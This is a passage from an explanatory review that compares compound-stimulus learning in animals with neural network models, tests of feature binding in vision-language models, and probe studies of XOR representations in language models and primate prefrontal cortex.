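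The same arithmetic predicts that a new stimulus with the shared features and no inhibition of its own will produce a response of 2, which is more than A or B produces and much more than AB does. But after training, Durrieu and colleagues' fruit flies avoided an unfamiliar odour less than they avoided the harmless mixture. Either the odours had little in common or the flies solved the task in another way.

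### Negative patterning with pictures

Eight years later, Mulwa (2025), a doctoral student of Mondragón and Alonso, built a model of this kind, described in *Self Organising Associative Representation Learning Model*. Mulwa used pictures of four coloured triangles as A, a cat as B and a large circle as the outcome. The circle was neither a reward nor a punishment, so the model learned to predict one picture from another.

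Each picture measures 256 by 256 pixels and passes through five convolutional layers, with four filters in each, and four pooling layers that shrink the result. This leaves four maps of 56 by 56 points, or 12,544 elements. The elements then form associations with one another. Leaving out settings for salience and timing, the weight from element *i* to element *j* changes by

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = (λⱼ − *V*ⱼ)(λᵢ − *V*ᵢ)

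Here *V* is how strongly the other elements predict a given element. This rule multiplies the prediction error for the outcome, which is the only error in Rescorla and Wagner's rule, by a second error for the predictor. The target λ also varies. It is highest when both elements are strongly active and falls as their activity diverges.

Mulwa gave the model 200 trials each of A+, B+ and AB- in random order. The response to AB rose at first but began to fall within about 20 trials, and by trial 100 it was clearly below the responses to A and B. At the end, A and B each had an associative strength of about 0.41 and AB had about 0.05. Adding the strengths of A and B would have given 0.82.

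The early rise matches results from fruit flies, which avoided the mixture most after one training cycle. Mulwa used the same settings for every task, including acquisition, extinction, blocking and conditioned inhibition, so the model needed no special tuning for negative patterning. The gap between AB and its parts is more informative than the absolute values, because 100 trials of A+ gave a strength of about 0.93 in one experiment and 0.58 in another.

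Mulwa's model has no built-in unit for AB, but it is only a partial test of the 2017 proposal, in which Mondragón and colleagues wanted backpropagation to shape the features. Mulwa's learning rule changes only the associations between elements, and the filters appear to keep their initial values. If so, the model is closer to a network with fixed hidden units and a trainable output, which can also solve negative patterning, than to a deep network that learns its features.

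A second task suggests that the model often adds its responses to the individual cues. In conditioned inhibition (A+, AX-), its response ended at about 0.55 for A and −0.08 for X, which add up to 0.47. Its response to AX was about 0.45. This is a poor result, since nothing followed AX and the response should have ended near zero. The failure is odd because the model's response to AB did fall to almost zero, and AX is the easier problem for a weighted sum.

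Mulwa attributes the success on negative patterning to shared and unique features, as in the 2017 sketch. Showing the trained model an unfamiliar picture that resembles A and B could test this explanation. If the shared features carry a strong positive weight and the unique ones a negative weight, the new picture should produce a stronger response than either A or B.

Mulwa also presents pictures of the model's internal activity as evidence of a configural representation. After training, A and B each evoke a pattern with traces of the circle, while AB evokes a dim pattern without recognizable features. But these pictures show what the learned associations predict, and the same associations determine the strengths of 0.41 and 0.05. A prediction close to zero should look dim whether or not the model has formed a new representation of the pair.

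### Patterning among distractors

Computer scientists have also borrowed compound tasks from animal research to find weaknesses in recurrent networks. The units of a recurrent network receive their own earlier activity as input, which lets the network carry information forward in time. *From eye-blinks to state construction* (Rafiee, Abbas and colleagues, 2020) presents three prediction problems designed for such networks, two of which involve compounds.

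The network receives a continuous stream of cues and updates its weights at every time step. It has to predict the return, which is the sum of future outcomes with later ones counting for less:

*G*ₜ = US₍ₜ₊₁₎ + γ US₍ₜ₊₂₎ + γ² US₍ₜ₊₃₎ + …

US is 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the prediction reaches.

In noisy patterning, each of several cues is either on or off at the start of a trial. The outcome follows four steps later if the cues match one of a set of rewarded patterns. One version has eight cues and eight rewarded patterns, each with four cues on and four off. Ten distractor cues appear at the same time but don't predict the outcome. On 10 percent of trials, the outcome fails to follow a rewarded pattern or follows an unrewarded one.

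Rafiee and colleagues compared three kinds of recurrent network with 10, 20 or 40 hidden units. One was a plain recurrent network, and the other two, LSTM and GRU, have gates that control what each unit keeps or discards. A fourth network, an echo state network, had 100 or 1,000 hidden units with fixed random connections, and only its output weights were trained. They chose the best settings for each network, then trained it for 2 million steps and averaged the results over 30 runs.

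The networks with trained hidden units had lower errors than the echo state network at all three levels of difficulty, even though it had many more units. Rafiee and colleagues attribute its higher errors to random features that do not suit the rewarded patterns. This agrees with the theorems that compare learned and fixed features on XOR.

All four networks did worse as the task became harder. The LSTM's error rose with the number of distractors and with the number of rewarded patterns. Its predictions matched the return in an example from the medium setting but not in one from the hard setting.

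Rafiee and colleagues calculated these errors by averaging the squared difference between the prediction and the return over every time step. A trial takes about 104 steps, and no cue is present on most of them, so the errors do not translate directly into the share of patterns that a network has learned.

The task may also allow a shortcut. Rewarded patterns always have four of the eight cues on, but the task description does not require this of unrewarded patterns. If the unrewarded patterns are chosen at random from all the others, only a quarter of them have four cues on. A network that only checked whether exactly four cues were on would then be right on about 88 percent of trials before noise is added. Such a network would be a more elaborate version of the one that solves negative patterning by counting cues.

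### Patterning across a delay

The second compound task, trace patterning, adds a gap between the cues and the outcome. This makes it especially relevant to unlimited associative learning (UAL), which includes both compound stimuli and trace conditioning.

A recurrent network has to store the cue pattern until the outcome arrives, and the training method has to link the resulting error to the effects of weights many steps earlier. The usual method, truncated backpropagation through time, traces the error back through a fixed number of steps. If the cues disappeared before those steps, the error cannot directly train the network to store them. Real-time recurrent learning avoids this cut-off by tracking how each weight has affected the network's present state, but in a fully connected network the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of hidden units.

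Rafiee and colleagues tested average delays of 10, 20 and 30 steps and trained the networks for 5 million steps. Some networks learned to predict the outcome accurately with the shortest delay, but none did with the longer two, even under real-time recurrent learning. The same LSTM and training method had handled all three delays when there was only one cue to remember and no patterns to tell apart. Adding a fading memory trace of each cue as an extra input helped, but less than in the one-cue task.

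Two hand-designed systems represent each cue by a set of features that become active one after another as the memory of that cue fades, and they predict the outcome from a weighted sum of these features. Both did well on the single-cue task at every delay but failed trace patterning at every delay, because they have no features for combinations of cues.

These artificial systems can easily have either trace conditioning or compound learning without the other. This does not refute Birch and colleagues' claim that the two belong to a natural cluster in animals.

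Later work made trace patterning more manageable. *Scalable Real-Time Recurrent Learning Using Columnar-Constructive Networks* (Javed, Shah and colleagues, 2023) used six cues, with exactly three on in each pattern, which gives 20 possible patterns. The outcome follows ten of them, chosen at random. Because every pattern has three cues on, counting them doesn't help predict the outcome.

| | Noisy patterning, Rafiee and colleagues | Trace patterning, Rafiee and colleagues | Trace patterning, Javed and colleagues |
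|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | 8 (one version) | 8 | 6 |
| Rewarded patterns | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Distractors | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Outcomes that break the rule | 10% | 10% | none |
| Average delay in steps | 4 | 10, 20 or 30 | 30 |
| Training steps | 2 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Approximate number of trials | 19,000 | 38,000 to 45,000 | 77,000 |

The last row follows from the other figures, with an average of 100 steps between an outcome and the next trial.

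Javed and colleagues reduced the computation needed for real-time recurrent learning by restricting the network's connections. In their columnar networks, recurrent units do not influence one another, so the training program can handle each unit separately. Their constructive networks learn one unit at a time, freeze it and let later units use it as an input. Columnar-constructive networks combine the two ideas. In the trace patterning experiment, they learned four independent units for 2.5 million steps, froze them, added four more that could use the frozen units as inputs, and continued adding units until they had 16.

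Javed and colleagues gave the networks the same limit of about 4,000 arithmetic operations per step and averaged the results over 100 runs. All the networks learned to predict accurately. Columnar-constructive networks had the lowest error, followed by columnar networks. Constructive networks roughly matched the best ordinary LSTM with truncated backpropagation, which had four units and looked back 15 steps. A ten-unit LSTM came close to the columnar-constructive networks, but it exceeded the limit, using about seven times as much computation.

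The advantage of building later units on earlier ones resembles the results of the staircase theorems. The LSTM with four units had ten rewarded patterns to recognize, so it cannot have given each pattern its own recurrent unit, as Pearce's network would. It must have represented at least some of them jointly.

This version of the task is still less strict than a biconditional discrimination (AB+, CD+, AC-, BD-), which balances every cue. When ten of the 20 patterns are chosen at random, a given cue has about a one in three chance of appearing equally often in rewarded and unrewarded patterns. Otherwise, the cue by itself partly predicts reward. A network can therefore reduce its error somewhat by learning about single cues, so a low but nonzero error may be partly due to elemental learning. Choosing balanced sets of patterns would remove this problem.

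### Competition between cues

When several cues predict the same outcome, what an animal learns about one depends on the others. In blocking, earlier training with cue A reduces what the animal learns about cue B when the two are later presented together and followed by the outcome. Mulwa's model shows this effect. After 50 trials of A followed by the outcome and 50 of A and B together followed by the outcome, B had a strength of about 0.11, compared with 0.36 in a group that had first learned about a different picture.

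The recurrent network in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) shows both blocking and overshadowing. Its units imitate a common type of cortical neuron that receives cues and outcomes in separate compartments. Learning brings a unit's response to a cue closer to its response to the outcome. When two cues appeared together from the start, neither came to predict the outcome fully, but their predictions added up to the full value. Making one cue's input 20 percent stronger gave that cue a clearly larger share of the prediction.

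This network produces cue competition without any configural learning. Vafidis and Rangel gave each cue its own population of units and added the two predictions:

*E* = *E*₁ + *E*₂

The network therefore cannot solve negative patterning, for the same reason that Rescorla and Wagner's original rule cannot, even though each population contains many interconnected units. Vafidis and Rangel acknowledge that separate populations make sense for cues from different senses or distant places, but not for all cues that occur together.

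A single cue can compete with a combination of cues. Suppose that an object's colour predicts the correct label, and so does an XOR rule about its shape and texture. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem about shortcuts suggests that gradient descent would learn to use colour before it learned the XOR rule.

Machine-learning researchers study such preferences with artificial images. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), by Hermann and Lampinen, inspired the image experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). The later work used objects that varied in colour, texture and shape, with ten options for each, and its tasks involved either the features of one object or relations among several. Its main conclusion is that how a network represents a feature depends on the feature's complexity and on when the network learned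 it.

A bias in representation differs from overshadowing because a network might represent a feature weakly and still use it correctly. Psychologists measure overshadowing by presenting the weaker cue alone and comparing the response with that of animals trained without the stronger cue. The equivalent test would compare a network trained on images in which colour and the XOR rule both predict the label with one trained on images in which only the XOR rule does. Both networks would then label images in which colour is uninformative, and overshadowing would appear as worse performance by the first.

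### Comparing speed with animals

Rafiee and colleagues note that animals learn eyeblink conditioning in a few hundred trials, whereas their networks need thousands. But ordinary eyeblink conditioning has one cue and one outcome, so the comparison does not show that networks are slow to learn compounds. No animal in the experiments described earlier had to learn eight rewarded patterns of eight cues among ten distractors. In the version by Javed and colleagues, each pattern occurs about 3,800 times if all are equally frequent, but they trained for a fixed period and did not look for the minimum number of trials needed.

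Vafidis and Rangel's network quickly learned simple associations between cues and outcomes. It took about five trials per association to learn two associations and about 32 per association to learn 16. Vafidis and Rangel consider this speed comparable with that of animals, but the number of trials grew exponentially with the number of associations, probably because learning one partly undid the others. Each association also involved only one cue at a time, so the network's speed is not evidence about learning that AB has a different meaning from A and B.

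Mulwa's experiment allows the closest comparison with animals, because it used the same negative patterning schedule as the work on rats and flies. The model learned to distinguish AB from A and B alone within 100 trials of each type, while flies did so after five training cycles. Even so, these counts are a poor measure of relative learning speed, because each fly cycle included many shocks and a programmer can make a model learn in fewer trials by raising its learning rate. The order in which a learner masters different tasks is a better comparison, since raising the learning rate speeds up all of them.

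### Tasks that the experiments leave out

None of these experiments tested a single network on all the patterning, biconditional and structural tasks. Mulwa tested negative patterning and lists biconditional discriminations as future work. Without results for both tasks from the same network, researchers cannot tell whether their order of difficulty matches the one Harris and colleagues found in rats.

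The benchmarks also provide little evidence about how networks handle new compounds. Their rewarded patterns are arbitrary, so a network cannot guess whether a new pattern will be rewarded. UAL requires only that a network can learn a new compound after encountering it. An experimenter could test this by adding a new pattern late in training and recording how many trials the network needs to learn it and whether it forgets the old ones.

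The benchmarks of Rafiee and Javed and their colleagues cannot test structural discriminations, in which displays contain the same features in different arrangements, because their cues are lists of on-or-off inputs with no positions to exchange. Mulwa's pictures do have a spatial arrangement, but the model would probably handle changes in it badly. Each element stands for one place on the map, and the model learns about each place separately. If the triangles and the cat swapped sides, they would activate different elements, and much of what the model had learned about them would no longer apply. The model would detect the change in arrangement, but it might not recognize the cat.

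## Behavioural tests of feature binding in large models

Large models that answer questions about pictures often have to keep track of which features belong to which object, something the networks trained on conditioning tasks never had to do. Researchers test this ability with displays that psychologists designed to study the same problem in people.

### Illusory conjunctions in people

Someone who glimpses a red X and a green O may report a red O. Psychologists call this mistake an illusory conjunction, because it combines features that belonged to different objects. In the classic experiment, Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people three coloured letters flanked by black digits. People had to report the digits first, then the position, colour and identity of the letters, and they often combined the letters' features wrongly.

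Treisman's explanation, feature integration theory, has two stages, according to *Attention and binding in visual working memory*. The visual system first analyses colour, shape and other features in separate, parallel streams. Attention then binds the features found at one location into an object. *The Importance of Being Relevant* describes the second stage as attention moving over a master map of locations. In *The eye that binds*, Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019) write that until attention reaches an object, its features are "unbound" and can change places with those of other objects. In Treisman and Schmidt's task, the digits took up attention that the letters needed. Patients with damage to the parietal cortex on both sides of the brain also often misbind features, according to *Parallel Distractor Rejection as a Binding Mechanism in Search*.

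The theory also explains how long people take to find an item in a display. They spot a blue square among red squares immediately, however many red squares there are. A blue square among red squares and blue triangles takes longer to find as more items are added, because neither its colour nor its shape is enough to identify it and people have to attend to the items one at a time. Psychologists call the first task feature search and the second conjunction search.

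*Demystifying visual awareness* disputes this reading of illusory conjunctions. Many of them occur at the edge of vision, where the eye and brain encode detail poorly. When the letters are at the centre of gaze, identifying letters and digits together may be too complex a task. Treisman and Schmidt also adjusted the display time until the task was hard but not impossible, and at that level of difficulty people will make the most obvious mistakes, including swapping features. So even in people, these errors may not come from a failure of binding.

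### From captions to search displays

The first binding tests for models that combine images and text used captions. CLIP, an influential model from 2021, learned to match pictures with their descriptions. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the main tests that followed. Winoground (2022) pairs two images with two captions that use the same words but describe different scenes. ARO (2023) tests attributes, relations and word order, and the title of its paper states that such models "behave like bags-of-words". A model of that kind treats "a red square and a green circle" and "a green square and a red circle" as the same caption. Some of the early tests had flaws, and the paper introducing SugarCrepe, a later test, called existing benchmarks "hackable".

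Newer vision-language models answer questions in words. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that these models process all patches in parallel, with no explicit step that selects a location. According to Treisman's theory, people make illusory conjunctions under the same condition.

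Search displays suit these models because an experimenter can vary the number of objects and the features they share. The models have no reaction time in the human sense, so most researchers measure errors instead.

### Search, counting and scene description

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on three tasks. In the search task, each image had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half also had a target. When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models answered every question correctly. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90 percent of the time with five objects, and their accuracy dropped substantially as the number of objects grew. The pattern was the same in scenes of three-dimensional spheres and cubes.

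The number of objects cannot fully explain the errors, since the models made none with many red circles. But the letter task also required the models to tell an L from a T, which may be harder than telling green from red, so the comparison does not isolate binding.

In the counting task, the models were accurate with up to about five objects and much worse with six or more. People can count about four to six objects at a glance, without going through them one by one. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects with similar representations. However, swapping the colours of identical objects changes nothing, so this task tests whether a model keeps objects separate, not whether it pairs their features correctly.

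The third task is a more direct test, in which the models had to list every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid ones. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that confuses their features might report a yellow X. The researchers measured errors as the number of changes needed to correct the model's list. Errors increased with the number of objects and were most common in the scenes with the most triplets.

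To Campbell and colleagues, these errors suggest that the models represent colour and shape separately and reuse them across objects. A model with a single representation for each combination, such as red-square or green-circle, would have no individual features to mix up. When features are reused, what a model learns about red triangles can carry over to other red things, but binding errors also become possible. George, Ward-Robinson and Pearce faced the same trade-off when they repaired Pearce's network.

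### Search results since 2024

Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, asked models to find a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, and name the quarter of the image that contained it. When the target had a unique colour, GPT-4o was right 85 percent of the time, and adding up to 99 distractors did not change its accuracy. When GPT-4o had to use shape, or shape and colour together, its accuracy fell as distractors increased. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B did worse overall, but they also did best with unique colours.

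Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, asked 1,250 people and three small Google models whether displays of 4 to 256 items contained a solid yellow square (or, in 3D scenes, a cube). The models had to answer without reasoning step by step. They made errors on fewer than 5 percent of displays when the target had a unique colour. They were also highly accurate when only its shape was unique, though errors rose moderately in large 3D displays. But when the distractors were yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles, errors reached 40 to 50 percent in large displays, which is about chance level. The colour-only and shape-only displays, a control that the earlier letter task lacked, show that the models could detect yellow or squareness among many items but had trouble finding the two together.

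Conditions that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between human and model error rates across 18 conditions. One exception involved two conditions with 128-item displays. The first surrounded the target with 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares, and the second with 42 yellow circles, 43 blue squares and 42 blue circles. The second was easier for people, probably because they could ignore everything blue and had fewer yellow items left to check, but it was harder for the models.

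Feature triplets can explain the models' result. With no target present, the first display contains no triplet that could produce an illusory yellow square, while the second contains many, such as a yellow circle, a blue circle and a blue square. A simpler version of the theory, in which errors depend on how many distractors share a feature with the target, predicts the opposite result, because all 127 distractors share one in the first display but only 85 do in the second.

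The newer models in *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) did much better. In the conjunction task, the target was a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Every model was perfect when all the distractors were black Ts. The table gives each model's accuracy on the conjunction task with 32 letters, measured over 50 displays.

| Model | Correct answers, 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
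| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended thinking | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

These scores, from June 2026, show that vision-language models do not all fail on displays of this size. In a harder version with only black letters, Opus 4.8 made almost no errors at any display size, and GPT-5.5 was still right 96 percent of the time with 32 letters.

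### Misses and false alarms

An illusory conjunction should make a model report a target that is not there, and some of Zhang and colleagues' results fit this prediction. In the largest displays of yellow circles and blue squares, the models reported a yellow square more than half the time when there was none, but missed a real one at most 9 percent of the time.

Other errors do not fit a binding explanation. When Zhang and colleagues added textured yellow squares to a 3D display, the models missed as many as 79 percent of the targets and made almost no false reports. They also missed about half the targets in the largest displays when the only difference was texture, a single feature that required no binding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models default to one answer when a display is too complex.

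GPT-4o seems to have done the same in Wick's experiment. Almost all the errors there were misses, so a model that was right on half the displays must have answered "no" to nearly everything. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) warns that weaker models often default to "false", which inflates their accuracy when no target is present. A low score on conjunction search is therefore not enough to show that a model mixes up features, and researchers also need to know whether its errors were misses or false alarms.

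### Swapped colours in photographs

Xu and colleagues looked for binding errors in photographs, each with a group of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars of different colours. They asked 9,580 questions, including what colour the leftmost car was, where the red car was and whether the middle car was red. They counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it matched another object in the group.

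The best commercial models still misbound features. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 80.1 percent of the questions correctly and misbound features on 5.8 percent. Qwen3-VL-Plus answered 81.5 percent correctly and misbound features on 9.3 percent. Five smaller open models misbound features on 13.7 to 34.0 percent of the questions.

About 80 percent of the misplaced features came from an object next to the one asked about, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. But most groups had only three objects, so a model that picked another object at random would choose a neighbour about 60 percent of the time. Some questions also asked for the colour of the car to the right of the red car, and a model that merely repeated "red" would have made an error that counts as coming from a neighbour. The effect of distance is therefore probably smaller than it would appear from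 the 80 percent figure.

Xu and colleagues then cropped the photographs closely around the object and asked directly about its colour. The table shows the misbinding rate before and after cropping for the 4,261 questions where they could do this.

| Model | Whole photograph | Cropped |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.6% | 15.6% |
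| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Cropping out the other objects helped the first three models considerably, as expected if those objects caused the errors. The accuracy of the two commercial models rose only slightly or fell, and they still gave colours that matched objects mostly or entirely outside the crop. Many of these answers may be ordinary mistakes about colour, such as calling a dark blue car black, that happened to match another car in the original photograph. If so, the misbinding rates for the best models overstate how often they confuse one object with another. But the cropped test also changed the scale of the image and the wording of the question, and either could have introduced new errors.

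A real confusion between objects is an illusory conjunction only if the model attaches a feature to the wrong object. A model asked for the colour of the third car from the left might instead miscount and correctly report the colour of the second car.

### Capacity, eyesight or training

Errors like those people make when hurried could mean that the models share a human limit on how many objects they can process at once. The errors could also come from an image encoder that loses detail, or from too little training on crowded scenes.

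Campbell and colleagues tried to reduce interference by spreading objects over several images. The models were given a pair of objects and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as same shape and different colour. When each pair had its own image, GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 91 to 99 percent. On a simpler task, naming all the features in the problem, it rose from 85 to 100 percent. Gemini Ultra 1.5 improved only from 56 to 60 percent on the main task, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains suggest that putting more objects in one image lowers accuracy. But separate images may also let the encoder use more patches for each object, so this experiment cannot rule out that the errors came from too little visual detail.

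Wick tested whether visual acuity limited the models' performance by blurring the letters while keeping their colours and positions. Both frontier models still found the targets, even when the letters were only a few pixels across. GPT-5.5 also used as much effort on sharp letters as on mildly blurred ones, so it probably had no trouble making out the shapes. Wick did not run this test on the older models that failed the search. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, cite earlier work in which the vision encoders held enough information for simple visual tasks but the language models failed to use it.

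Burden and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on displays with up to 49 distractors, where the target differed only in shape. Ten examples improved accuracy modestly. Training on 100 or 1,000 examples improved it greatly, including on displays with up to 99 distractors. Accuracy still fell short of what the model achieved with a uniquely coloured target, so a shortage of training data explains only part of the problem.

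Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, compared two ways to train Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 displays of 50 coloured letters. One version of the model answered immediately. The other first listed the coordinates, shape and colour of each object, one at a time. Training displays never had more than one target, and both versions became almost perfect on such displays. When the displays had more targets, which should make the task easier, only the version that listed the objects continued to do well. On a counting task, the accuracy of the version that answered immediately fell to zero for numbers larger than those in training, apparently because it had learned statistical shortcuts.

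The target combinations in the tests, such as a grey L, had never been targets in training. This makes the experiment more relevant to unlimited associative learning than most of the others, which measure what a trained model perceives without any new learning. But the model already knew the colours and letters, and it learned from worked answers rather than from outcomes that followed a stimulus.

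Budny and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a lack of serial processing: the models do not examine parts of an image in turn. They found model accuracy tended to fall on the tasks where people slowed down. Models counted overlapping shapes better when each had a different colour, possibly because they could then list the shapes in words. Different colours also make the edges of overlapping shapes easier to see, so a weak encoder could also explain this result.

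Listing the objects in words before answering does not always help models. When Xu and colleagues tested this, InternVL3's misbinding rate fell from 14.0 to 9.7 percent, but LLaVA-1.5's accuracy dropped by more than 22 percentage points. Campbell and colleagues also told models to describe each shape first in the search task, and the models still failed in crowded displays. Those failures are therefore an imperfect match for the errors of people who have to answer at a glance.

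Wick used the length of a model's reasoning text as a substitute for reaction time. GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens (words or pieces of words) for each extra item in a conjunction display when the target was present, and about three more when it was absent. People show the reverse pattern, taking about 9 milliseconds longer per item when the target is present and 26 when it is absent, because they have to check more of the display to rule a target out. GPT-5.5 therefore writes more reasoning for larger displays, much as people take longer, but it probably does not check them in the same way.

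The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are harder to reconcile with the serial account. It was as accurate as GPT-5.5 but typically produced only about five tokens per display, so a model can find a conjunction among 32 letters without working through them in writing. Its answers don't show whether it separates the objects in some internal sequence or binds them all in parallel. Evidence from inside a model can be more specific. For example, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced binding errors to failures in an internal code that indexes objects by their position.

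## Measurements inside trained networks

Researchers study how a model distinguishes objects by measuring what information its hidden units carry and changing the units' activity to see which parts affect the model's answers.

### Probes and interventions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each unit. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers:

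*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The experimenter chooses the probe's weights so that the sum is positive when a statement about the input, such as "the picture contains a red square", is true and negative when it is false. The network does not change. The experimenter then tries the probe on new inputs, because a probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones.

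A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a network with fixed, random hidden units learns A+, B- using only units that respond to A or to B. If another hidden unit happens to respond to A and B together, a probe can read out that conjunction, but removing the unit would not change the network's answers.

Interventions can test whether a network uses a signal. Experimenters remove the signal (ablation), add it, or replace it with activity recorded from a different input. The most convincing result is a specific change that the hypothesis predicts, such as a model naming Bob's city when asked about Alice's. A general drop in performance is weaker evidence, since almost any damage to a network can cause one. A useful control is a random change of the same size, which should have less effect.

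### XOR in a language model

If a network stores two facts separately and all four true/false combinations are equally common, a linear probe can get at most 75 percent right on their XOR, for example by answering "yes" whenever either fact holds. Higher accuracy means the network has combined the facts nonlinearly.

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found such combinations in a language model that had no apparent use for them. He gave LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements about which country a city is in. Half contained "not", and half began with "Alice:" while the rest began with "Bob:". A linear probe on the 14th layer could detect almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", although this information does not obviously help to predict text. The probe still worked after Marks adjusted the data so that no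 linear probe could detect "not" by itself.

The layer has 5,120 units, more than the roughly 2,400 statements Marks fitted the probe to, so only the accuracy on new statements is informative. Other researchers had mixed results with similar tests. One reached at most 75 percent accuracy with a different model. Another found that accuracy for a small model, Pythia-70m, exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer and at one point in training.

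### Random mixing

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a wide enough layer of rectified units with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable without any training, provided that only a few inputs are on at once.

In a simplified case, each unit has one weight from A and one from B, each either +1 or −1. We can then compare the units whose two weights have the same sign with those whose weights have opposite signs.

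| Present | Average output, same signs | Average output, opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B alone | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference is 1 only when both A and B are present, so a probe that adds up the first group and subtracts the second computes AND. Weighted sums of this layer can also recover A and B, so a weighted sum can compute XOR as A + B − 2 × AND. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out over many units. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many units.

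Marks ran a control that counts against explaining the LLaMA result this way. He shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned but kept much of its statistical structure. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but they did no better than 75 percent on the XOR. In a simulation another researcher posted in reply, random layers made XOR readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it applies to wide layers with few active inputs. It also shows only that suitable probe weights exist, not that a few thousand examples are enough to find them.

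Training may produce the mixing instead. If features A and B share some units, the network will represent A slightly differently when B is present, and a probe can detect the difference. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a small network trained to compute AND for all pairs of its inputs. Every hidden unit contributed to every output, and the post suggests this overlap as a reason why XOR is so often readable. In LLaMA the XOR signal was also faint, appearing only in directions with less variation than those that tracked "not" and the name.

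If the XOR of two features is readable, the network could learn negative patterning (A+, B+, AB-) for those features by changing only its output weights. Readability is not evidence that the network has learned anything about the pair, so it cannot count as configural learning.

### Mixed selectivity in monkeys

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, found that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also respond to combinations of several aspects of a task.

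Such a mixture can be linear or nonlinear. Suppose a neuron fires twice a second at rest, seven times for A and five times for B. If it fires ten times for both, it adds the two effects, and a population of such neurons is no better than a list of separate features. The population's four activity patterns (for nothing, A, B and both) then lie in a plane, and a weighted sum with a threshold can separate them in 14 of the 16 possible ways, all except XOR and its opposite. If some neuron instead fires 15 times for both, the fourth pattern leaves the plane and all 16 become possible. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, Rigotti and colleagues showed that nonlinear mixing raises the number of dimensions a population's activity occupies, and the number of possible classifications grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

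Researchers still disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited amounts in both areas it compared. Mixing is also easy to produce. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9 percent of units in a simulated reservoir (a recurrent network with fixed random connections) showed mixed selectivity.

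A more recent experiment separates the mixing present early in training from what learning adds. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two macaques learned a biconditional discrimination by classical conditioning. A blue or green stimulus appeared, then a square or a diamond. Reward followed blue with square and green with diamond, but not the other two pairs. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still. As they learned, they increasingly ended unrewarded trials early by looking away.

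Wójcik and colleagues could decode colour, shape and their XOR with linear probes in the first quarter of training. By the last quarter, colour and shape had become harder to decode, while the XOR was about as decodable as before. If they had measured only XOR decoding, they would have seen little change over training.

Early in training, the neurons' preferences for colour, shape and XOR looked random, but later many neurons responded mainly to the XOR. A probe fitted to blue trials also became much better at reading the XOR on green trials, which random mixing would not produce. A neuron that merely signals expected reward would pass this test too, so Wójcik and colleagues added two new colours that followed the same rule. By the end of training, the neurons represented the new colours much like the old ones even before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward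 was coming.

Simulated networks without recurrent connections developed the same XOR-selective format when trained to solve the task with as little total activity as possible. Both the monkeys and these networks kept the combination and lost some of the information about its parts. This result is close to Bronfman and colleagues' idea of learning a compound "only as a whole", but fits less well with Jablonka and Ginsburg's requirement that the parts remain discernible.

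### Patches of the same object

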